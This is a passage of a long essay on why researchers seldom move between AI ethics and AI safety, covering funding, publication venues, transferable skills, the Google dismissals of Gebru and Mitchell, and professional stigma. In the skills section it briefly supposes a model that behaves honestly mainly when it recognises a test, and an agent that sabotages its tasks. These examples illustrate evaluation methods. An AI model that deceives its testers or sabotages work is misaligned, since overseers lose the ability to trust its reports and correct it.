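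Even this comparison overstates the funding for fairness research, because Humanity AI covers much more than research on AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a coalition that supports the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. The first pooled grants, in May 2026, totalled just over $18 million, including $10 million set aside for an open call. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists 12 recipients, none of them a university computer science department. They include the AI Now Institute, a journalism centre, a group that defends students and Gebru's institute, DAIR, which received $500,000. European funding is smaller still. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports €2.4 million of new funding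 in 2025 and a record 325 proposals.

Coefficient's largest safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, was 320 times the size of DAIR's. This gap doesn't show that safety took money from ethics. If Coefficient had spent less on AI safety, the money would more likely have gone to its other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, than to AI ethics work such as audits of hiring software. Ford and MacArthur were also expanding their own work on AI. The distraction argument is therefore weaker for private money than for attention, because the donors on each side are mostly choosing between different alternatives.

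Competition is more plausible inside NSF, where both fields can draw on the same budget. The fairness calls ended on schedule in 2021, because NSF and Amazon had agreed on three years from the start. The safety call that opened in 2023 therefore does not appear to have replaced them.

Some funders have paid for work in both fields:

- NSF funded both programmes described above.
- Schmidt Futures, an earlier philanthropy of the Schmidts, sponsored FAccT in 2019, and Schmidt Sciences now funds safety research.
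- OpenAI sponsored FAccT in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, expects to give about $250 million to AI safety and related work in 2026, by Manifund's estimate.
- Coefficient opened a call in 2026 for $10 million to $30 million of work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) notes that this included research and policy but was not meant for building new health tools.

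The last of these is close to AI ethics because it deals with who benefits from AI. It also shows that a researcher can take a safety funder's money without changing fields.

### Why the money drew so few across

Coefficient says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If money alone moved researchers, a billion dollars a year should have attracted them. Something else must be holding them back, and one obstacle is access.

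By Manifund's estimates, the funders in its table expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though this counts some money twice as it passes between them. The six that take general applications account for about $140 million, or 8%. Most of the rest find grantees themselves. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't take applications for safety funding, and Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, doesn't answer most proposals. Coefficient had calls open in November 2026, but only for training, events and similar work. It had moved its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that expected to give away $11 million in 2026, about 1% of Coefficient's total.

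Finding grantees through personal contacts favours people the grantmakers already know. FAR.AI used a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to support academics, but explained in *Grantmaking* that it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacked the staff to assess more. It planned to open public calls later. Until then, a fairness researcher with the right skills but no contacts in AI safety could not apply. Because researchers in the two fields seldom write papers together, she would have been less likely to be nominated, and without a grant she would have had fewer chances to meet people who could nominate her.

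She might also object to the donor. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, sought AI governance projects that would help reduce catastrophic risks. Its list of those risks began with "the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI", according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. To apply, she would have to explain her work in those terms. The earlier NSF programme spent money from the same donors but didn't ask applicants to mention extinction. An agency in the middle can therefore remove much of what a researcher dislikes about a funder, though the donor's name would still appear in her acknowledgements.

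The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave people outside effective altruism another reason to be wary. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of the movement, and its Future Fund had quickly become a major donor to AI safety and other longtermist causes. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. The bankruptcy administrators later tried to recover some donations. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

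The collapse of FTX showed academics the risk of relying on a donor's promises. If a professor admits a student on the promise of three years' funding and the donor fails after one, the professor has to find the money for the other two. It was also embarrassing to have taken money from a fraud, even unknowingly. Still, FTX explains only a small part of the divide. Most fairness researchers had never depended on its money, the two fields were already divided before 2022, and today's main safety donors survived the collapse.

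Fear for her independence is a more lasting reason. Coefficient, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic, invests in some AI companies. In October 2026, it tried to address this conflict of interest by announcing that it would, by default, give its shares in such companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes a financial motive to favor lenient policy, but not the friendships between funders and people at the companies.

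A researcher who criticises AI safety in public may also wonder whether she could lose a grant for it. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant after learning of public statements by the recipient that it called "objectionable, disturbing" and contrary to its values. The organisation that runs its grant rounds also said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Both decisions could be reasonable, and funders of every kind avoid people whose conduct they dislike. But "inflame and coarsen" is a vague standard, and a researcher who regards AI safety as a dangerous ideology could easily imagine a funder applying it to her.

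Researchers might give these reasons, but funding records can't show how many had them. Someone who never applies doesn't appear in a funder's accounts, whether she objected to the donor or hadn't heard of the call for proposals.

### Company money in AI ethics

Staying in AI ethics doesn't guarantee independence either. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), the best-known account of the problem, came from inside the field. It argued that technology companies support the conference partly to certify their commitment to ethics, and that their presence marginalizes the people whom algorithms harm.

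Young and colleagues listed the conference's sponsors for 2019 and 2021. In 2019, five of the 11 were companies: DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify and Twitter. In 2021, six of the 11 were companies, including Facebook and OpenAI, and the others included foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Young and colleagues call companies the primary sponsors, but companies made up only about half of the list each year, and the paper doesn't give the amounts. There is stronger evidence of company involvement among the people running the conference. At least nine members of its steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation, while few organisers came mainly from civil rights or activist groups.

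Their main example is an audit of Pymetrics, which sold software for screening job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University tested the software against the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the software passes 50% of men, for instance, it should pass at least 40% of women. The software met the standard, and FAccT published the audit in 2021.

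Pymetrics funded the work and set the limits of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive, worked for it. The published paper disclosed this and stated that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. But reviewers may not have known about the company's involvement, because FAccT did not require full funding disclosures during review that year and reviewers did not see the authors' names. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

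Young and colleagues object that the company chose a narrow test of fairness and that probably nobody would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They don't show that the result was wrong. They have good grounds for suspicion, because reviews of clinical trials have found that company funding is associated with results that favour the company, even when the methods are sound. However, they cite no similar measurement for AI. FAccT began asking for more detailed funding disclosures in 2022.

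Companies also fund many individual researchers. Young and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a large majority of AI ethics faculty at leading US computer science departments had received money from big technology firms. A researcher in such a department who rejects safety money because it comes from rich technologists might not apply the same rule to her own grants.

Gebru's position is more consistent, since she criticises the companies and her institute takes money from foundations. AI safety researchers can also seek funding from foundations independent of the companies, though it isn't easy to get. The Astralis Foundation, which expected to give about $100 million in 2026, refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, but it doesn't accept unsolicited applications.

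### Cuts to federal grants since 2025

Researchers who distrust both kinds of donor could seek government funding instead, but in the United States it became much less dependable. In April 2025 NSF announced that it was cancelling grants that did not match its new priorities, such as those on misinformation or on diversity, equity and inclusion. It cancelled well over a thousand grants within weeks, though courts later ordered it to restore some.

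Fairness research was an easy target because of its vocabulary. In its 2021 call, NSF asked for work on "inclusivity" and social bias, and encouraged proposals from institutions that serve underrepresented groups. A grant written to fit that call could contain words that put it at risk four years later.

However, the cuts probably did little damage to the Fairness in AI programme. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* announced the last 13 projects in early 2022. Projects were limited to three years, so most would have been ending by the time the cancellations began, unless NSF had granted extensions. Fairness grants from NSF's general programmes were more exposed. Cancelled grants from the special programme can be found by searching lists of cancelled awards for "FAI", which NSF required at the start of their titles. Finding the other cancelled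 fairness grants would require reading the award summaries.

The loss of future grants may matter more than the cancellation of existing ones. When the accent professor's money runs out in 2025, she finds no new Fairness in AI call and an agency that has turned against the subject. Meanwhile, safety funders are expanding. If funding cuts lead researchers to switch from AI ethics to AI safety, she is the kind of researcher who should be likely to switch.

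The publication studies described earlier can't show whether that has happened. The co-authorship data end in 2025, and many papers from that year were begun before the cuts. Safety papers have become more like ethics papers, but this could have happened either because ethics researchers started calling their work safety or because safety researchers took up ethics topics. A proper test would follow researchers who lost grants and similar researchers who kept theirs, and compare their research questions before and after April 2025.

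It would have to look at the questions because labels are easy to change. The professor could describe her next project as research on the reliability of speech recognition in unfamiliar conditions and win a safety grant for it, while her students continued to study accents.

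## Separate venues and standards of research credit

The professor's students will eventually apply for jobs with the papers they wrote on the speech recognition project, whoever funds it. AI ethics and AI safety publish partly in different venues and reward different methods, so papers that would get a researcher hired in one field may count for less in the other. How much a researcher would lose by changing fields depends on her specialty. A fairness statistician could still use most of her skills and publications, but a sociologist of technology probably could not.

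### How papers become jobs

A university department that advertises a junior professorship can receive hundreds of applications. The hiring committee can't read every paper, so it relies heavily on where the papers appeared and on letters from senior researchers. In the United States, a new professor typically has about six years before the university asks outside experts how important her work is and decides whether to give her tenure, a permanent post. Both hiring and tenure decisions depend on people who know her field's venues and trust the reviewers there.

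Computer scientists treat a paper at a selective conference as a finished publication, whereas sociologists and philosophers mostly count journal articles and books. AIES tries to accommodate both. *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, its call for papers for October 2026, lets authors print only a one-page abstract in the proceedings, because some journals refuse work that has already appeared at a conference. A sociologist can therefore present her findings at AIES and still publish them in a journal that her department recognises.

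The organisers welcomed participatory and critical work as well as technical papers, and the conference draws its programme chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences and philosophy. FAccT has a similar mix of disciplines. A researcher who submits a study based on interviews with 20 welfare claimants has a fair chance of getting a reviewer who knows how to judge interviews at either conference.

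The 2026 topics also included the control and alignment of AI systems. A fairness researcher could send her first safety paper to a conference that her department already counts, so she need not lose academic credit by changing her research problem. She is more likely to lose credit if she also moves to a safety organisation, because many of these organisations publish differently.

### How safety researchers publish

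Safety researchers often release their work as preprints (papers posted online before peer review), company reports or forum posts. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article by Celia Ford in Transformer, explains how this system developed. Until recently, most academics considered alignment a fringe subject, and universities couldn't afford the computing power to train the most advanced models. Many safety researchers also expected human-level AI within a few years and did not want to spend that time waiting for reviewers. Ford discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

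Much AI safety discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum popular with the rationalist community, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Safety researchers also meet at their own workshops. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers gathered just before NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

This system has advantages. Anyone can read the work for free, and forum readers often give detailed comments within days. Conference review in computer science is slow and sometimes poor, partly because overworked reviewers delegate reviews to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". The 2026 AIES conference began on 12 October, but papers were due by 21 May. If a researcher found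 a dangerous flaw in a model that May, the company might have replaced the model before she could present her paper.

But AIES accepts work that is already online as a preprint, so she could have published the flaw in May and still had the paper reviewed. The need for speed explains why researchers post first, but some never submit their work to a conference at all. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed three reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him by 2023: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

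Avoiding outside reviewers has drawbacks. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with mainstream venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. Ford also cites a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI to the ape language research of 50 years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. Reviewers who don't share the researchers' worries are well placed to notice such a mistake.

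Companies also review their researchers' papers before publication. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. A former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. This matters to a fairness researcher known for audits that embarrassed companies, because she can't list a paper on her next job application if her employer blocks it.

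In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that long blog posts and closed-door meetings still had more influence in AI safety than the mainstream media. It cited an earlier survey of 17 prominent safety experts, whose main complaints about their own community included "being too insular". But the article is mostly about the field's distance from the public, which can persist even if researchers publish at ordinary conferences.

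Many safety researchers now publish at conferences. Commenters on the 2025 article in Transformer said it was a few years out of date, and that most people in MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, publish at a main conference. The commenters gave no figures, but Silva and Oduro's finding that conference papers on safety have increased supports them. That finding doesn't show how much other safety work appears only on forums or in company reports.

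### What each record is worth

A fairness researcher who publishes at NeurIPS has a record that both ethics and safety researchers can judge. This is common, since most of the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro counted appeared at general conferences. A researcher who has published only at FAccT or AIES, or in sociology journals, has a harder time moving into safety, because a safety employer may not know how selective those venues are or how to recognize a good paper from them.

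A professor with 15 years' experience of auditing algorithms may find that contacts matter more than publications when she tries to move into AI safety. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. MATS offers outsiders another way in, but applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. It is also for people early in their careers, so it would not suit her.

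The Alignment Forum's rules also favour people already in the community. To become a member, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good alignment work on LessWrong, and the moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A professor with 20 papers at FAccT would therefore still have to earn that trust. One technical researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* thought there was "probably some prejudice" in the safety community, where people believe much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia.

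Moving in the other direction is risky for a fairness researcher, because a university committee would struggle to compare three forum posts and a company report by 40 people with another candidate's four conference papers. If she spends two years doing safety work at a company where she can't publish, she will return to the academic job market with a gap in her publication record. She will lose little if she joins a group that sends its work to NeurIPS, so it would help her to ask about publication before she accepts.

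The risk is greatest for people who do not yet have a permanent academic post, since a tenured professor can spend a year on forum posts without endangering her job. Doctoral students face more risk but also have more to gain financially. Ford puts the average computer science stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Someone who never wants to return to a university may not care what a tenure committee would think.

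### Skills that carry over

Many of a fairness statistician's methods answer questions in AI safety with little change. Causal inference, which separates the effect of one factor from everything else that changed, is a good example. Suppose a company retrains a model to be more honest, and the share of deceptive answers in its tests falls from 8% to 2%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the tests. A researcher could compare the old and new models on both obvious and disguised tests:

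| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 8% deceptive | 2% deceptive |
| Disguised test | 8% deceptive | 7% deceptive |

These hypothetical results would disappoint the company, because the model behaves better mainly when it detects that it is being tested. A fairness researcher would recognise the design and might use it to check whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly only when they resemble the cases in a known audit.

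Ordinary statistics are just as useful. If an agent never sabotages its task in 300 test runs, the true rate of sabotage could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that ran the agent a million times a day could see up to 10,000 acts of sabotage a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and auditors learn to question assumptions of this sort.

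Fairness researchers are also used to arguing about construct validity. An industry researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then declare it "the metric for goodness". A researcher who has disputed whether a risk score measures crime or only arrests could usefully ask what a benchmark for "honesty" or "harmfulness" measures. Auditing skills also apply to safety research, although safety researchers are more likely to call the work evaluation or red-teaming.

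Participatory design, fieldwork and critical theory probably earn less credit in technical safety groups. In participatory design, the people a system affects help design it. Fieldwork involves observing and interviewing people where they live or work, and critical theory examines how institutions and ideas keep some groups in power. A year of fieldwork may produce a detailed account of a single organisation but no score for the next team to improve on.

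That account could still be valuable for safety. A sociologist at an AI company could find out who has the authority to stop a training run, whether engineers ignore an alarm that goes off too often, and what happens to the careers of people who raise concerns. Testing the model would not reveal any of this. Researchers who study industrial accidents have examined organisations this way for decades. Her methods would suit the problem, but she would have to persuade an employer who mostly hires people to test models.

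Critical theory is harder to fit in. A theorist might conclude that the company has too much power and should not build the system at all, and a team that has to test the system on a deadline can't do much with that conclusion. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate and noted that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. If safety employers accepted that criticism of the technical agenda, they would have a reason to hire more people from outside computer science.

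### What researchers say about studying people

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17. They asked about research that collects data directly from people, such as surveys, interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Of those surveyed, 32 worked mainly in technical research, 26 in sociotechnical research, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy or ethical theory. Most came through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which attracts both communities, so the sample leaves out many people who avoid such events. Only seven participants worked in industry.

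Participants first rated how often they studied people and how useful doing so would be in their work. In every area, they valued such research more than they practised it. They then considered four risks: the loss of programming skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions and human extinction. For each risk, they rated methods that involved people, such as interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems, and methods that did not, such as automated tests.

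On a five-point scale, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than the others for serious risks that were already present. Among technical researchers, the advantage was 0.42 points. For future risks, it was 0.33 points smaller in both groups. The estimated advantage for a serious future risk such as extinction was therefore 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers, but only 0.09 among technical researchers.

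Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue methods that involve people. The survey shows only that technical researchers value these methods less than sociotechnical researchers do, and the sociotechnical researchers could be overvaluing them. Technical researchers also did not rate automated methods higher for either kind of serious risk. A sociologist may face less hostility to her methods than she expects, at least from people who attend conferences like IASEAI's.

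Participants also rated how much various barriers had limited their own research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average, 2.6. The table gives the averages for several other barriers.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
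| Uncertainty about how to do it | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| Worry about acceptance at usual venues | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Worry about career opportunities | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Worries about publication and careers ranked near the bottom, which is evidence against credit being the main obstacle. But the question was about adopting a method, not switching fields. Also, people who had left research because their fieldwork didn't count would not have been at the conference to answer it.

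One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies of people but wanted to return to computational benchmarks, where he could get a good result in a few months. The colleague was short of time partly because computer science rewards people who produce papers quickly. The same interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had lost a grant and abandoned a study of people that would have cost $300,000.

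Junior researchers depend heavily on their supervisors. One interviewee, a doctoral student, had an adviser who cared only about benchmarks and achieving general AI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" the sociotechnical questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The interviewees were volunteers, and most had some experience of studying people, so their accounts can't show how common this is. But they suggest that a researcher may lose credit within computer science because of her methods, long before she applies for a job in safety.

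### Becoming the "ethics person"

Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe that experience first-hand in *Abstracted Away*. They are graduate students at elite American universities, trained in computer science, who recorded 16 hours of conversation about their time in AI research and analysed it for common themes. They say they don't offer their testimony as a general theory. They also left out identifying details to protect the people involved, so readers can't hear the other side.

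In one account, an introductory course taught students to predict insurance risk from medical records. For the assignment, they had to delete the records of people whose data were too far from the norm, then reflect on who those people were. The students recognised themselves among the groups they were deleting, but had to delete the records anyway because a program marked the work and accepted no other approach.

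Later, some established researchers warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in their area, since colleagues might then overlook their computational skills. If the warning was accurate, a label that helps a researcher at FAccT can count against her in a technical group. A safety employer might also wrongly assume that someone who has published on ethics can't write good code, though Raman and colleagues were not describing safety groups.

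Their discomfort led them to look to fields such as law, education and health policy rather than AI safety. They found the community they wanted in a group based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, where one of the papers they discussed was Gebru and Torres's critique of the ideologies behind general AI. People who leave mainstream AI research because they find it too narrow are unlikely to choose a technical safety group, especially if they accept that critique.

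### Conferences for both fields

IASEAI's conferences are the most ambitious attempt to bring the two communities together. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes the first, held in Paris in February 2025, as a free, invitation-only event for people who had submitted a statement of interest or an abstract. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference a year later.

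Researchers from both fields can attend the same conference without combining the fields in their papers. IASEAI's proceedings, published in July 2026, contain 58 items in alphabetical order of author. The 25 from Li to Scher include a paper on whether advanced models can act stealthily, one on fairness in recommendation systems and one proposing an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Only one of the 25 titles names both fields. In that study, Roytburg and Miller describe the fields as "two largely parallel tracks".

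Titles are weak evidence because a paper can combine two fields without saying so in its title. One of the 25 papers is about testing how models respond to users who show signs of psychosis. The researchers use a safety evaluation, which they check against clinical judgement, to study a present harm to a vulnerable group. Scoring the full papers for engagement and integration, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did for other venues, could settle whether they combine the two fields.

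A workshop at the 2026 conference had a more promising subject, social choice, which is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Call for Submissions* (Holliday, 2025) invited papers on social choice and its use in both AI ethics and AI safety. Suppose 100 people rate a sentence written in a dialect so that a model can learn what counts as offensive. The ten who speak the dialect find the sentence harmless, but the other ninety don't know the dialect and find it offensive. Under majority rule, the model learns to avoid the sentence. A fairness researcher would object that the rule silences the ten speakers, and an alignment researcher would ask whose preferences the model should learn, but both would have to find a better voting rule.

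Two people interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* were less impressed by the conference as a whole. One said the attempt to connect the communities "didn't quite work this year". The other thought it still reflected safety more than ethics, because "the safety groups have money and presence". These are the views of only two people, but both had reason to want the conference to succeed.

Some smaller machine learning venues bring parts of this research together. The workshops on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, which began at NeurIPS in 2023, invite work on both the fairness and the safety of language models. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that Roytburg and Miller included in their data, covers security, privacy and fairness. Most of the work at both venues is computational, so they are more accessible to a statistician who studies fairness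 than to a sociologist.

Mixed venues also need an established reputation before publishing in them can help anyone's career. IASEAI's *AAAI Press Proceedings Submission* explains how authors can publish their conference papers with an established academic press, which makes the papers easier to count as research credit. But hiring committees have had years to learn what a NeurIPS or FAccT paper is worth, and IASEAI had held only two conferences by late 2026. A student whose best paper combines fairness and safety therefore has good reason to send it to one of the older conferences, even if the reviewers there know only one of the two fields.

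## The cost to a researcher's standing

A fairness researcher who could keep her grants and publication record might still hesitate to move into AI safety because of what people would think of her. Her old colleagues could take the move as a sign that she believes in the extinction scenarios or has sided with the AI companies. Her new colleagues could regard her earlier work as unimportant. Well-known people on both sides have made statements that justify these fears. But they were talking about ideas, companies and each other, not ordinary researchers who changed fields, so the penalty for moving is an inference.

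### What her old colleagues might think

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (November 2022), Gebru accused effective altruism of driving the AI research agenda and starting "a race to proliferate harmful systems". Researchers who agree with her would probably think that a colleague who moved from studying AI's harms to a safety group was now helping to cause them.

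A milder version of the complaint is about who is speaking. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the May 2023 statement on extinction the day it came out. They called its signatories "a powerful group of AI technologists" and argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. A colleague who shares this view might not object to a study of how models deceive their testers, but would want to know who funded it.

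In a July 2023 essay, Emily Bender objected to journalists' questions about a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety, calling the word ahistorical. The essay, whose opening OODA Loop reproduced, contrasted people who address "actual harms" with people whose fears come from fantasies about all-powerful machines. On that view, a researcher who moves from ethics to safety gives up a real subject for an imaginary one.

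Signing a statement can suggest more than the signer meant, and taking a new job is harder to qualify afterward. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the extinction statement and explained his position on his blog within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he worried about catastrophic risk, especially from systems that act directly on the physical world, but expected people to see new dangers coming. He ended the post by telling himself to stop signing group statements.

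### The Google dismissals

The suspicion of company interests stems partly from disputes that thousands of researchers followed in the winter of 2020–21, when Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) gives the fullest account. In November 2020, a Google executive ordered Gebru to retract "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on the dangers of language models, or remove her name and those of several team members. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. In a separate email to a list for women at Google's main AI lab, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". The executive rejected her offer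 and ended her employment at once, citing parts of that email.

Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. They largely agree on what she wrote, so the dispute is mostly about whether a conditional offer to leave later counts as a resignation.

Google and Gebru disagree more sharply about the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed an email from each side. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the paper had arrived for review a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing. She received the criticisms only through a confidential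 document that her manager was allowed to read to her. FAccT's reviewers later accepted the paper, which counts against Dean's view of its quality but doesn't settle whether she had followed the internal rules.

Mitchell believed that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources, she wrote a script to retrieve notes about discriminatory incidents from her company email account. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It told Axios that she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both accounts could be true, since she may have broken Google's security rules to collect evidence of discrimination. On the day it fired Mitchell, Google also finished an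 internal investigation into Gebru's exit, but it did not release the findings.

More than 2,000 Google employees and 3,000 other people signed a letter defending Gebru, according to The Stanford Daily's *In solidarity with Dr. Timnit Gebru*. FAccT's executive committee suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, though another sponsor, DeepMind, was also a Google company. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at a Canadian university, turned down a Google grant of up to $60,000. In KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, he said he had applied because he thought Google was building a "potentially industry-leading ethical AI team".

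That May, Dean conceded that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. The company said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. "There's a limit to how much you can protect people," Deborah Raji, the auditing researcher, told Simonite, speaking more broadly about working inside technology companies.

This affects AI safety because many safety researchers work in companies, where they test their employer's most valuable models. One Google employee told Simonite that resistance to critical research grew as the research got closer to search and advertising, which made the company's money. Papers outside ethics were affected too. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had changed a different paper on language models so that it played down the problems and no longer mentioned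 Google's own technology.

But the dismissals are a reason to distrust companies, not AI safety. They would deter a researcher from a fairness job at Google as much as from a safety job there, and they are no reason to refuse a safety post at a university. People in AI ethics also drew different lessons from them. Gebru founded an independent institute, whereas Mitchell joined another AI company, Hugging Face. Simonite reported that ethics jobs outside companies were scarcer and paid much less, particularly for people without a doctorate in computer science.

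### What her new colleagues might think

After Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, a CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru. He said her group's concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. An opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2023) quoted him and contrasted his departure with the risk Gebru had taken by speaking out while she still worked at Google.

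Hinton's remark was correct by Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but it sounded dismissive as a comment on a researcher who had lost her job. Meredith Whittaker, who had clashed with Google's management before leaving in 2019, told Fast Company that Hinton was on a "redemption tour" and "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks much earlier in their careers. An ethics researcher who joins the field Hinton now speaks for might expect some of her friends to remember this criticism of him.

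The contempt predates these disputes. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, attended a discussion of AI risks on the sidelines of a 2015 conference at Google. One group argued for focusing on present harms, including bias. The people worried about existential risk retorted that, with humanity's future at stake, nobody should care about a quarter-point difference on a mortgage. Weber recalled that he almost expected a fistfight, according to Mint's *How Worried Should We Be About AI's Threat to Humanity?*, a reprint of a September 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article. On a 30-year loan of $300,000 at 6%, a quarter of a point costs the borrower about $17,500, which someone who studies lending discrimination would see as money taken from a family because of its race.

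Weber was recalling a single meeting from eight years earlier, and Häggström's account is friendlier. He found that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics, although he had expected the two sides to be about equally hostile when he planned his essay. The safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethics researchers' work, only about being told to stop discussing their own. However, they may leave that work alone because they don't think it matters much.

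Remarks on forums popular with effective altruists are mixed and anecdotal. One commenter had the impression that safety people rate fairness research somewhere between useless and very slightly good. Another had found that a few of the most committed would always see work on bias as a waste of time. By contrast, an effective altruist called the dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell unfair in the post *How to engage with AI 4 social justice actors*, and argued that both deserved as much support as possible.

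For a researcher who moves from AI ethics to a safety team, indifference may be a bigger problem than hostility. Her colleagues could be pleasant and still treat her ten years of work on discrimination as time spent before starting on the real problem. She would then have to earn again the standing she had in her old field.

### The stigma on AI safety itself

Safety researchers used to worry about their own reputations. In *Facing AI extinction*, published in April 2023, Krueger (2023) asked why so many AI researchers played down the risk to humanity. He described a briefing at which the White House press secretary couldn't help laughing when a reporter asked whether AI might kill everyone. In the *Wall Street Journal* article, he said there had been "a taboo that you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person", and that this would affect a researcher's job prospects.

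David Krueger, then at Cambridge, initiated the extinction statement partly to break this taboo. "I wanted researchers to know that they're in good company," he said. A list of names can break the taboo without changing anyone's opinion about AI. If 200 researchers are privately worried and each believes hardly anyone else is, seeing the other 199 names makes it safer for all of them to speak.

Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that researchers had "feared for their careers" if they talked about extinction. He says he raised the subject at every opportunity for over a decade, and he still became a professor, so speaking up didn't always end badly. But his case is weak evidence that the taboo was harmless, since anyone it had driven out of the field would be less likely to testify as a professor of machine learning. Krueger is also a campaigner, and some of the silence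 he attributes to fear may have been disagreement.

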